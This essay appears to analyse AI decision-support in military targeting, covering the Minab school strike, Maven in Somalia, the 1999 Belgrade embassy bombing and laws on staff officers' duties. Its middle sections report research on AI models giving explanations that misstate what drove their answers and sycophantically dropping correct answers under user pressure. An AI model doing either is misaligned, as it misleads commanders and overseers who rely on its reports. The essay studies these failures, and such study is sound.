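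In October, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in the military's internal review. As EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays it, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the specialists' role.

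Bloomberg's sources describe a link to AI, but not a model mistaking a school for a base. The false label was already in the records, and a list that officers typed by hand from the same records could have contained it too. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the UN mission concluded in September that American forces had aimed at the school building itself and hadn't hit it by accident while attacking the base. That is compatible with a false label, because people who took the building for a naval facility would have aimed at it. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime.

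A slower review could plausibly have saved the school, though nobody has shown that it would have. The site had changed visibly, but Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason for doubt unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. That comparison takes time, and Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, says that hundreds of new locations had reportedly been added to the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. It was unclear whether the school was one of them.

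No official finding settles any of this. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, and Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections. Common Dreams also reported this plan in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call at Minab. He is probably right. But if the mislabelling account is true, that person thought the target was a naval facility, so nobody decided to attack a school. Authorship of the decision depends on whether the pace left any real chance to test that false belief, which the Pentagon's report could show. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional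 hearing in September told members that human approval may not be enough for control over AI-enabled decisions.

### What the Somalia figures can prove

One study has tried to measure whether civilians are safer when armies use such software. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, counted casualties from alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven's image-recognition models reportedly arrived there. Airwars concludes in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) that civilian harm rose and that there is no evidence the software reduced it. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the third row, which is derived from the first two.

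| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the number of strikes, which rose 2.4-fold, while deaths per strike rose by about a third. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance, since it compares only about nine strikes with a little over thirty.

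The study also has no comparison group. Shortly before Maven arrived, Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. That alone could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody can compare those strikes with the rest. According to an article republished by Hiiraan Online, Airwars' broad criteria also risk counting other forces' strikes as American, though they help expose covert American ones.

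So the study can't show that Maven caused any of the deaths or that it was harmless. It can't even rule out that Maven saved lives, because the looser rules might have led to more deaths without it. The figures still weaken the claim that AI had made American strikes in Somalia safer, since a large benefit should have been visible and wasn't. They also show why accuracy per strike is an incomplete measure. Software that made each strike a third less deadly to civilians would still increase civilian deaths if it helped an army strike more than twice as often.

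### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of the software have a good reply to the arithmetic, which is that the commander can use the time saved on preparation. Captain Dennis Williams of the Royal Canadian Air Force, who took part in DASH 3, told Henley that AI can free up time "to focus on the human aspects of warfare". Suppose the colonel's staff needs ten hours of a twelve-hour day to prepare three plans, leaving her two hours to judge them, or forty minutes each. If software prepares the same three in minutes, she has nearly four hours for each.

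This works as long as she still gets three plans. Her time per decision is the time available divided by the number of decisions, and software can raise both. In the example, it raises the available time sixfold at most. Kochavi's figures imply that the number of targets rises several hundredfold. Commanders get more time for each decision only if somebody decides not to use all the time saved on more targets.

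An army could make that decision by starting with how long each review should take. If it thinks a nomination deserves seven minutes, each reviewer can handle about a hundred in a twelve-hour day, and the army caps the list at that number per reviewer. Some real guns will then go unattacked and may kill the army's own soldiers, so the cap, like the score threshold for detections, belongs in the commander's guidance. Without a cap, the care given to each review depends on how fast the software produces nominations, without anyone having decided that it should.

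The other reply is that a larger set of options can widen the commander's choice. Ohlund's example is a bomber that could attack from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling, jamming and other support. Software can explore many such paths and keep the unused ones open in case the situation changes, which a tired staff with 19 minutes can't do. If one of the extra plans gets the bridge with half the casualties and no officer had thought of it, the colonel has gained a real choice that she wouldn't have had from her staff alone.

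But a hundred variations on one attack don't widen the commander's choice, and she can't read a hundred plans. Somebody has to reduce them to a few that differ in ways she cares about, which again means a filter whose rejects she doesn't see. She still gets a wider choice if the filter selects plans for their differences, but if it keeps only the highest-scoring ones, it may well give her three near-identical plans.

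A wider choice of targets can mean more people to attack. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, the men inside were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two of them died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the software gave the commander a mistaken target that he wouldn't otherwise have had.

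### A president's few minutes

Long before AI, the United States had a system for choosing a nuclear response in minutes. Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and a military aide stays nearby with a briefcase that holds, among other things, a summary of prepared attack options. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast much less. Very little of that time would remain once officers had detected the launch, confirmed it and reached the president. In his memoir *An American Life* (1990), Ronald Reagan wrote that he would have six minutes to decide and wondered how anyone could apply reason in that time.

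A defender of machine-made options could cite this menu, which other people wrote. The president would choose from it under extreme pressure, and everybody would call the decision the president's.

The comparison fails because a president can prepare for the decision. Planners spend months or years developing nuclear options from guidance that the president approves. A president can study the options in peacetime, question the planners and demand others. The first joint plan, in force from 1961, offered little except an all-out attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. John F. Kennedy's administration made the planners add alternatives, including some that avoided striking cities. A president who has done this work can use six minutes to apply a judgement already made, much like the colonel who had lain awake thinking about the river. A president who has skipped the briefings is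 in the same position as an officer reading a machine's list for the first time.

Slow human planning also hides rejected options and leaves some entries unexamined, so a commander can lose track of a long target list even without software. When General George Lee Butler took over Strategic Air Command in 1991, he went through the thousands of targets in the nuclear war plan and struck out a large share of them, as Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013). By then, several presidents had been responsible for a list that apparently nobody of Butler's rank had examined in such detail.

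No one defends the six minutes as a good way to decide, either. Supporters accept them because missiles already in flight would leave no more time, and critics want the United States to give up the option of launching before those missiles land. A few military targets impose similar deadlines, such as a rocket launcher that will drive off within minutes, but most buildings don't. The site at Minab had been in American records for years, so any hurry in reviewing it came from the campaign's timetable.

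## Can the commander question a machine as a staff officer can be questioned?

One of the twelve suspected gun positions around the colonel's bridge is behind a mill, and her intelligence officer, a captain, wants to shell it. She asks what evidence he has. He says a drone picture from four that morning shows a long shape under a net, with fresh tracks leading up to it. She asks why it couldn't be a farm trailer. He says the farmers have left, so anything that moved last night belongs to the enemy. He got this from a division report, which turns out to be two days old. When she asks what else he looked at, he mentions a similar shape beside a barn, which he left off the list because people live across the road. She asks how sure he is about the mill, and he says, "Two to one, no better." She tells him to send the drone over again and ask the scouts whether anyone lives there. Forty minutes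 later he withdraws the nomination because there is washing on the line, which suggests that someone does.

In two minutes of questions she traced his claim to its source, exposed an assumption, learned what he had dropped and why, heard how sure he was, and sent the work back. She also drew on eight months of working with this captain, which have taught her that he is right about guns roughly two times in three and talks faster when he is guessing.

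When a commander chooses among options her staff prepared, the choice is her own partly because she can question the officers and get their true reasons. How far she can do the same with software depends on the kind of software.

### A score and a heat map

A scoring model gives a shape in the drone picture a score, such as 0.87 for "gun". If the army has tested the model on similar ground, and 87 of every 100 shapes with that score were guns, the score is a better guide than the captain's estimate of "two to one", because it is based on more cases than he will see in his career.

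Some software also shows which parts of the picture raised the score. It can do this by covering a patch of the picture, scoring it again and measuring how far the score falls. Suppose covering the net lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.80, while covering the trees beside it lowers the score to 0.45. The colonel then knows that the score depends mostly on the trees, an assumption that nobody wrote down. Gallitelli recommends these displays, called feature-importance heatmaps, to help commanders trace a recommendation back to its data and assumptions.

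Heatmaps can mislead, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can directly observe what a model relied on. Researchers therefore have to judge explanations by indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. For example, covering the trees with a grey square makes a picture unlike anything in the model's training, and the score may fall for that reason alone. A heatmap also couldn't have exposed the captain's mistake, because his belief that the farmers had left wasn't in the picture.

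The model can list every shape that scored below its threshold, but the low score is the only reason available for leaving a shape out. The commander gains nothing by sending the work back until someone supplies a new picture.

Gallitelli also describes a US Army Research Laboratory scheme for what a machine should show its user. The machine should show its current and proposed actions, then its rationale and constraints, and finally the predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. This covers most of what the colonel asked the captain, but not which options the system rejected.

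### Why a fluent answer may not be the reason

A language model can answer all the colonel's questions in good English. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which analysts receive a ranked target list with sources, confidence levels and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. When one target is about to move, an analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already in the area. The system returns one, with a note that the available bomb has a larger blast radius. This exchange looks very much like questioning a staff officer.

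However, the explanation may not describe what produced the recommendation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the computations Claude used to add 36 and 59. One set estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which it had not used.

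*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains its answer in a further round of computation, which starts from that answer. This round may not use whatever led to the answer, so the explanation may just be a plausible story made to fit it.

Suppose a system nominates the mill mainly because an old database lists it as a military depot. When the colonel asks why, the model, which has access to the whole file, generates an answer that cites the net, the tracks and the clear view of the road. Every statement may be true, but she will spend her few minutes checking the tracks and will never learn about the database.

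Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the text could be part of what produces the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested how well this text reports what influenced the answer. Twelve reasoning models with downloadable weights answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases the hint changed the answer, and the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence about 70 percent of the time. The rate was 54 percent when the hint was an expert's opinion and 36 percent when it was an answer the model had supposedly given before. This is a problem for a headquarters, where a senior officer's opinion and the last briefing are probably among the most common influences on an answer.

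A commander who reads only the final answer may learn even less. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. This supports Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal that the Pentagon preserve readable reasoning traces, though someone would also need time to read them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to tests like Young's, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that mentioning the hint doesn't show that the hint had any influence. Young's result also depends on how the cases are judged, since a second method Young used counted 83 percent of the same cases as acknowledged.

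*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that reading a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, and for the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. So the explanations contain information about how a model decides. The colonel could use them to anticipate what her system will nominate next, but they don't rule out other influences on the nomination in front of her.

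Later research on Claude's internal workings suggests how explanations can be informative and still leave out so much. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns that Claude can report on and uses for multi-step reasoning. While Claude processed a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Its report drew on the replaced pattern, while the well-practised skill of continuing text did not need it. These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. If ranking targets works more like continuing a passage than like multi-step reasoning, the model may be unable to report much of what went into the ranking.

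A machine's reasons for rejecting an option look even less reliable. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between candidates described in short profiles, then say what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. In one of three designs, this moved the choice towards the rejected candidate more than an irrelevant sentence did. In the other two it made no clear difference. These models are far weaker than the best current ones, but the colonel could still check any system's complaint against the file.

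The commander also cannot safely rely on a language model's account of how sure it is. According to *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), changing the framing can change statements such as "I'm uncertain" while the model's functional state stays the same. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models have some awareness of their internal states, but calls it "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

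### "Are you sure?"

Sending work back carries another risk, because the colonel's doubt can change a model's answer even if she has no grounds for it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives users the answer they want instead of an accurate one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that a military system might underestimate civilian harm because an accurate estimate would hinder the mission.

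In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for a particular answer. The models gave way, flattered the user or otherwise slanted their answers in 26 to 64 percent of 390 conversations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this and set them in everyday life, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it would happen in a headquarters.

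A standing instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 27 to 3 percent. The instruction also made most of the models colder towards users, which matters less at a targeting board than in a conversation about a divorce. The judge, itself a language model, found no run in which a model refused to change its position when new evidence called for it. The colonel therefore does better to give the model new evidence than to tell it she has doubts.

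But expressing doubt can be useful even when the questioner offers no evidence. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small models multiple-choice questions and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When allowed to reason at length, one of the models abandoned 3.6 percent of its right answers on a set of science questions and corrected 49.6 percent of its wrong ones.

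change in accuracy = share wrong × share corrected − share right × share abandoned

At these rates, the challenge does net harm when more than about 93 percent of the first answers are right. If the same rates held for a list of 1,000 nominations, 950 of them real guns, the colonel's challenge would remove about 25 of the 50 false entries, along with 34 real guns. The list would be slightly less accurate overall, though she might accept that if the false entries were homes.

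The commander could also treat a changed answer as a sign that the entry needs rechecking, rather than as a correction. The model would have changed its answer on about 59 entries, and officers who rechecked only those would find half of all the errors. These rates come from one small model's answers on an exam, so her software's rates would differ, but the method works whenever software changes its answer much more often on false entries than on true ones.

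Questioning the model works less well if she tells it what she thinks the shape is. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that when an objection named an alternative, most models trained as assistants gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. If she says "surely that's a trailer" and the model agrees, she has learned little. The captain might also agree out of deference, but she has had eight months to learn to recognise that.

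### Officers rationalise too

People are also poor at reporting what influenced their choices. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason. The captain may likewise have put the mill on his list because it was in the last picture he looked at, and thought of the tracks as a reason only afterwards.

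Officers also flatter and conceal. Gallitelli writes that American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy deaths and played down their own losses to please their superiors. Units kept reporting the body count even though, in a study he cites, only 2 percent of American commanders thought it an effective measure of success. Questioning doesn't reliably expose flattery or concealment. The operations officer who wanted to keep a rival's battalion away from the ford could answer every question the colonel asked about the soft banks without revealing his motive.

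Training can produce something similar to an ambitious officer's wish to please, even though software has no rivals and no prospect of promotion. Yao and colleagues measured models at several stages of training and found that the tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent before developers trained the models to be assistants, and present in every version afterwards. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that developers tune models for user satisfaction rather than truth, and that users can't tell an honest error from an attempt to please them. Still, an army can instruct its software to put accuracy first and then measure whether the instruction worked, which is hard to do with an ambitious officer.

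The colonel can also ask software the same question in five different ways, at any hour, without causing offence. She should probably start a new session each time, because 94 percent of the failures that the judge cited in Pulipaka and colleagues' study came after the model's first reply.

### Reruns instead of reasons

The commander can also run the machine's whole analysis again with one fact changed, which no staff can offer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses this to test whether a model's explanations are faithful. A model judges someone who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, then judges the same case with the word "secretly" added to the description. If the verdict changes, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

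The colonel could have the software rank the targets again on the assumption that people live in the mill. If the mill drops off the list, its nomination depended on its being empty, regardless of what the model wrote about nets and tracks. The captain could try to reconsider the target on the same assumption, but he would remember his first answer, which could influence his second.

One rerun isn't enough to show whether an assumption matters, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for identical inputs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes. Suppose the model puts the mill on the list in 18 of 20 runs when the file records that the farmers have left, and in 5 of 20 when it records that they are at home. The assumption clearly matters in that case, but if the counts were 18 and 16, the difference could easily be chance.

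She also has to know which fact to change. She hadn't suspected the captain's assumption until a follow-up question revealed it. Software can spare her the choice by removing each item in the file in turn, which would take 600 runs for a file of thirty items at twenty runs each. But this method misses errors that appear twice. If two databases both list the mill as a depot because one copied the other, removing either label leaves the mill on the list, so neither label seems to matter. Someone who knew where the labels came from would remove both.

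Reruns can also check a model's own account of what would change its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their answer to it would change, then tested whether the answer changed. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But Young found no strong link between a model's size and how often its reasoning acknowledged a hint, so larger models alone may not solve the problem.

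If the system logs every input, an investigator can establish exactly which pictures and labels it had when it nominated the mill, whereas a tired officer may not remember a week later what he had seen. The log doesn't show which inputs affected the nomination, but the investigator can use it to rerun the nomination with the same version of the model.

### Letting the machine ask the questions

Some proposals reverse the roles and have software test the commander's plan. Gallitelli wants doctrine to describe AI as a tool for generating, refining and testing courses of action, and to spell out the commander's responsibility for questioning or rejecting its output. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* reports that the Pentagon's Thunderforge programme aims to combine drafting plans with automated wargaming of courses of action. A headquarters could use such a tool only to test the colonel's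 own plan to cross at the ford.

Doubts about whether the software's explanations are faithful matter much less when it flags a problem that someone can check. If it reports that the far bank is too soft for vehicles, an engineer can test the ground. The report is right or wrong regardless of how the software produced it. The doubts matter more for a recommendation, because the colonel relies on the software having taken into account many things she can't check separately.

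Sycophancy remains a problem, since a model may criticize a plan too gently if it is told whose plan it is. But a model instructed to find ten faults will probably list ten, even for a sound plan, and the colonel could waste her evening on them. She can guard against both problems by submitting the road plan and the ford plan together, without saying which is hers.

The software's results are harder to interpret when it finds nothing wrong. Her staff could test it by planting faults in the plans they give it, such as taking the bridge but leaving nobody to hold it. If the software finds nine of ten planted faults, the fact that it found no problem with the ford is moderately reassuring, at least for the kinds of faults they planted.

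### Who vouches for the mill

Software can do some of the captain's work well, but not all of it.

| What the colonel wants | What software can give her now | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The source of a figure | An exact record, if developers built the system to keep one | Little, though the source itself may be wrong |
| The assumptions | Reruns with one fact changed | A reliable way to find assumptions that nobody put in the file |
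| The options it dropped | A complete list | Trustworthy reasons for dropping them |
| How sure it is | A score tested on similar ground | Words about confidence that mean the same thing each time |
| Better work after she sends it back | A new answer in seconds, and revision when she supplies evidence | Fresh evidence, unless it can direct a drone or ask the scouts |

Several of these gaps may close. Researchers are already training models to give more faithful explanations, and software could eventually give better reasons than most captains do. An AI agent with control of a drone could also have sent it back for a second look at the mill.

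Even if a machine explained itself better, it wouldn't have the captain's personal stake in the answer. If he had made up the drone picture, the colonel could have removed him, which is part of why she could rely on things she had no time to check. Nobody can punish software, and withdrawing a faulty version gives the next one no reason to be more careful.

Testing can partly replace the colonel's knowledge of a captain's record. An army can test a model on thousands of cases and share the results with every headquarters, which gives her far more evidence than she has about any captain. But those results describe only the version tested. In Young's tests, two models from the same developer, DeepSeek, acknowledged the hints 75 and 90 percent of the time. If a contractor updates the software overnight, the earlier results may not apply to the model the colonel uses the next day.

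Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name an accountable individual for every engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. This could restore the colonel's ability to question a recommendation, but only if that person can answer her. An analyst who has looked at the picture, checked the age of the division report and judged the odds is a staff officer who used a tool, and she can question him as she questioned the captain. If he can only read out the model's explanation, he can confirm that he read it correctly but can't vouch that there is a gun behind the mill.

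## Who else can object before the options reach the commander?

Other people besides the colonel could have kept the mill off the target list. An analyst at division might have had newer pictures of it, and the brigade's lawyer might have asked who lived there. A patrol from one of the battalions might have spoken to the miller that morning. When the colonel approves something she has no time to check, she relies partly on these people having had the chance to speak up.

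Contestability is how far people in the process can challenge an option and have it changed or withdrawn. It depends on the whole headquarters and its neighbours, because the people who might object know different things and have different powers.

Analysts who vet a target can send it back for better evidence. A legal adviser can't forbid an attack, but a commander who overrules one will have to explain why if the attack goes wrong. In American staff work, a section that disagrees with a proposal can refuse to concur, and the proposal's author is then expected to answer the objection before the commander sees it. Some headquarters also have a red team, a group assigned to argue against the plan. Battalion commanders brief their own plans back to the colonel after they receive her order, which gives them a chance to tell her that the ford is too deep. The division above her can refuse a target.

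People who object before the options reach the commander also help to frame them. If the lawyer quietly persuades the S-3 to drop a plan, the colonel may never learn it existed. She keeps more of the decision if she sees both the plan and the objection.

### How an embassy got onto a target list

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff. The bombs hit the building the crew had aimed at, and people at several levels had reviewed the target.

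Two official accounts describe how this happened. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999) is the account an American under secretary of state gave the Chinese government that June. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999) is the CIA director's statement to a congressional committee in July, where John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, testified with him.

In March the military command in Europe told the CIA that it was looking for targets. CIA officers proposed the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav forces. They had its street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti in New Belgrade, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer tried to work these out from three maps, none of which showed the directorate.

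The officer marked two hotels and a party headquarters whose addresses were known, all about a mile to the east. Lines drawn from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti would give the position of number 2 if house numbers ran the same way along parallel streets. The US military teaches this kind of technique for finding a rough position in the field. In New Belgrade some of the assumptions were wrong, and the officer settled on the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

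The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, but nobody explained or asked how the officer had found the building. The agency didn't normally assemble complete target packages and had no guidelines for doing so. It sent this one to the Pentagon and to European Command without any warning that the location was only approximate.

Military reviewers asked whether the directorate was a legitimate target, how its loss would affect the war and what else the bombs might damage. They noticed a sports facility nearby, which was one reason they chose to attack at midnight, when the facility would be empty. But they checked the location by comparing the coordinates on the target sheet with those a mapping analyst had entered in the database, a process Tenet called circular.

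The no-strike list, a register of embassies, hospitals and other places that forces must not attack, should still have stopped the strike. But it listed the embassy at an address about four miles away, which the Chinese had left in 1996. As Pickering told the Chinese, the target and no-strike databases were not built independently, so they repeated the same outdated information. The right address was in the Belgrade phone book and in an American report from 1997. Nobody asked the American diplomats who had visited the new building.

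The officials disagree about the Pentagon's role. Pickering said a review there had found nothing new, whereas Hamre testified that a review should have taken place in Washington but hadn't. Tenet thought everyone involved had "assumed that there would be another check someplace else".

### The officer who had doubts

One officer did object. According to *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing* (Dejevsky, 2000), he was on loan to the CIA from another agency, and targeting wasn't part of his job. He had heard of the nomination by chance and remembered seeing a few years earlier that the directorate was a block away from the building on the target sheet.

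According to a New York Times investigation, summarised in FAIR's *New York Times reports on embassy bombing investigation*, he first tried to raise the matter eight days before the bombing. A mapping official tried and failed to arrange a meeting between him and another officer, then sent him six more pictures, which confirmed his doubts.

On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned the officer responsible for the target at a task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve a discrepancy. He didn't yet know that the building was on the strike list. That evening he found information that supported his doubts, but he left for two days of training without passing it on. When he returned to his office on Friday afternoon, he learned that the attack was that night. He couldn't reach the officer he had spoken to before, and when he tried another, he heard that the bomber was already on its way. No one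 took his doubts to a senior officer. The officers in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate.

The headquarters could have stopped the strike. Hamre explained that the military gives people further down the chain of command the authority to stop an attack but not to start one, and that officers had used it several times in the campaign. In principle, then, one person with good grounds can stop a strike. That didn't happen here because the officers who took the calls didn't recognise the caller's questions as good grounds. In FAIR's summary, they said that he hadn't made his questions "sound grave enough".

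Swan (2000) reported in *CIA-Embassy* that in April 2000 the CIA dismissed one employee and punished six others, including four managers. A lawyer for one of them said it was unjust to blame individuals when a system was at fault. The agency's director commended the officer who had raised doubts.

China didn't accept the explanation. In *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000), its Foreign Ministry objected that American maps clearly marked the embassy, that the two buildings looked completely different, and that it was hard to believe every level of review had failed. The American account is detailed and consistent, but it comes from the government that dropped the bombs. The congressional committee did interview the officers on both ends of the telephone calls, and its chairman thought they had simply miscommunicated.

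### Many reviewers, one database

Layers of review work well when reviewers make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 20 percent of bad targets, independently of the others, all three will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. But if 10 percent of the bad targets result from an undetected error in a database that all three trust, all three will miss at least that 10 percent.

share missed = share hidden + (1 − share hidden) × (miss rate)^(number of reviewers)

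Three reviewers now miss 10.7 percent of errors (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008). Adding two more lowers that only to 10.0 percent. The original three could instead consult a separate source, which at Belgrade could have been a phone book. If that source exposes half of the hidden errors, they miss 5.8 percent.

Tenet wanted people who had served in a city to review and approve the proposed targets there. Hamre agreed in principle but pointed out that American forces had flown 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 Gulf War, too many to check every target this way. Both also wanted each target folder to state how the analyst had located the building and how certain the location was. An army could ask for the same information about any target that software nominates.

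Relying on one model could make shared errors more common, because a single mistake can affect the nomination, the estimate of civilian harm and the summary that the lawyer reads. The lawyer may seem to be a separate check but see only what the system has selected. A model that mistakes a certain kind of warehouse for a barracks may also repeat the error in every town, whereas a wrong label in a database affects one building.

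Using several models would help, but perhaps less than hoped. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Answering test questions is different from selecting targets, but the result is a reason to doubt that a second model from another company would provide a fully independent opinion.

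On the other hand, the reviewers in 1999 shared an error without using any model, and software might have exposed it. A program that searched every available record could have found the 1997 report and flagged its conflict with the no-strike list. Such a program might also have found the analyst's reportedly unseen note about the school at Minab. Software that brings neglected evidence to the reviewers makes shared error less likely. If it only gives them all the same summary of the same records, it probably makes such errors harder to catch, because the summary looks like one more check.

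### What the law asks of staff officers

The duty to check a target doesn't fall on the commander alone. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and refrain from deciding on an attack that would probably cause excessive harm. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

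The word "plan" naturally covers staff officers, but some states have tried to narrow the article's scope. When Switzerland ratified the treaty in 1982, it declared that these duties bound only commanders of battalions and larger units, a reservation it withdrew in 2005. Britain holds that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack falls only on people who have the authority to do so and can do so in practice.

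The captain who nominated the mill arguably had his own legal duty to check it, which a program doing his work would not have. If a program replaces him and nobody else examines the evidence, the colonel may be the only person left with a duty to verify the target, and may also have the least time to do it.

In the High Command trial of 1947–48, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried senior German officers. It held that staff officers lack command authority, so they aren't guilty merely because troops in their command committed crimes. But a staff officer who puts a criminal idea into the form of a military order, or makes sure the order reaches the units, commits a crime himself.

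Those the tribunal convicted included Walter Warlimont, deputy chief of the armed forces' operations staff, and Rudolf Lehmann, head of their legal department. Warlimont had helped prepare the order to kill captured Soviet political officers. Lehmann had worked on a decree that largely freed German soldiers from prosecution for crimes against Soviet civilians. Neither could escape responsibility by saying that someone else had made the decision.

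This ruling gives staff officers a strong personal reason to refuse a criminal plan, but it does much less to prevent honest mistakes. By the American account, nobody involved in the Belgrade bombing knew that the building was an embassy, and the CIA dismissed one employee and reprimanded others. If software takes over a careless officer's work, the main loss is therefore a person who could be disciplined rather than prosecuted. Developers can also build software to reject some unlawful requests, but the threat of a trial has no effect on it.

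### The reasonable commander

A commander who decides on an attack must also judge whether it is proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians would not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers assess this judgement by the reasonable commander standard, asking what a trained and competent commander would have decided in similar conditions, acting in good faith on what was known at the time. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia referred to a reasonably well-informed person making reasonable use of the information available. A commander with bad information may therefore have acted lawfully, but one who ignored an obvious way to check it may not have.

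Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that AI decision-support systems strain this standard because it requires commanders to reason about each case themselves. A software's casualty estimate may pull the commander's judgement towards it, even when newer information suggests a different figure. Commanders may also assume that the system has accounted for everything that matters. Those who follow it repeatedly may lose the ability to make the assessment without it.

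Dorsey sees this as part of a longer trend towards turning legal judgements into numbers. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, which the United States and some allies have used. It sets a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may need no higher approval. The law sets no such number, because whether harm is excessive depends on the military advantage.

The cutoff also determines who gets to object. Suppose the colonel can approve strikes that are expected to kill fewer than ten civilians, and must send the rest to division. Software estimates that a strike on a building will kill eight, where a careful analyst would have expected twelve. Because the estimate is below ten, the colonel can approve the strike herself, and the division's lawyers, who are best placed to find the mistake, never see it.

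Dorsey sets out to describe risks and doesn't measure how often they occur. A human analyst's estimate can also influence a commander's judgement, and cutoff values can be used without AI. She overstates her case in suggesting that algorithmic processing leaves no room for uncertainty, since many models produce probabilities. Her concern about the commander's own reasoning doesn't depend on that claim.

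The standard could also change. If most trained commanders come to accept the software's estimates, accepting them may become what a reasonable commander does. That might be an improvement if the estimates were demonstrably better than human analysts' estimates. But a commander who distrusted the software would then have to justify herself, and one who never questioned it could cite common practice.

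### Who takes the staff officer's place?

If software frames the options, several people do parts of what the captain did. None of them does all of it.

| | Influence on the options | When they can object |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the model learns to recognise and how it ranks the results | Before release or in a later update |
| Vendor | Which models and features the product includes, and on what terms | Mostly when negotiating the contract |
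| Data owner | Which places carry which labels, and how current the labels are | Whenever the data change, if anyone consults them |
| System operator | Which settings to use and which results to pass on | Before the strike, given time and authority |

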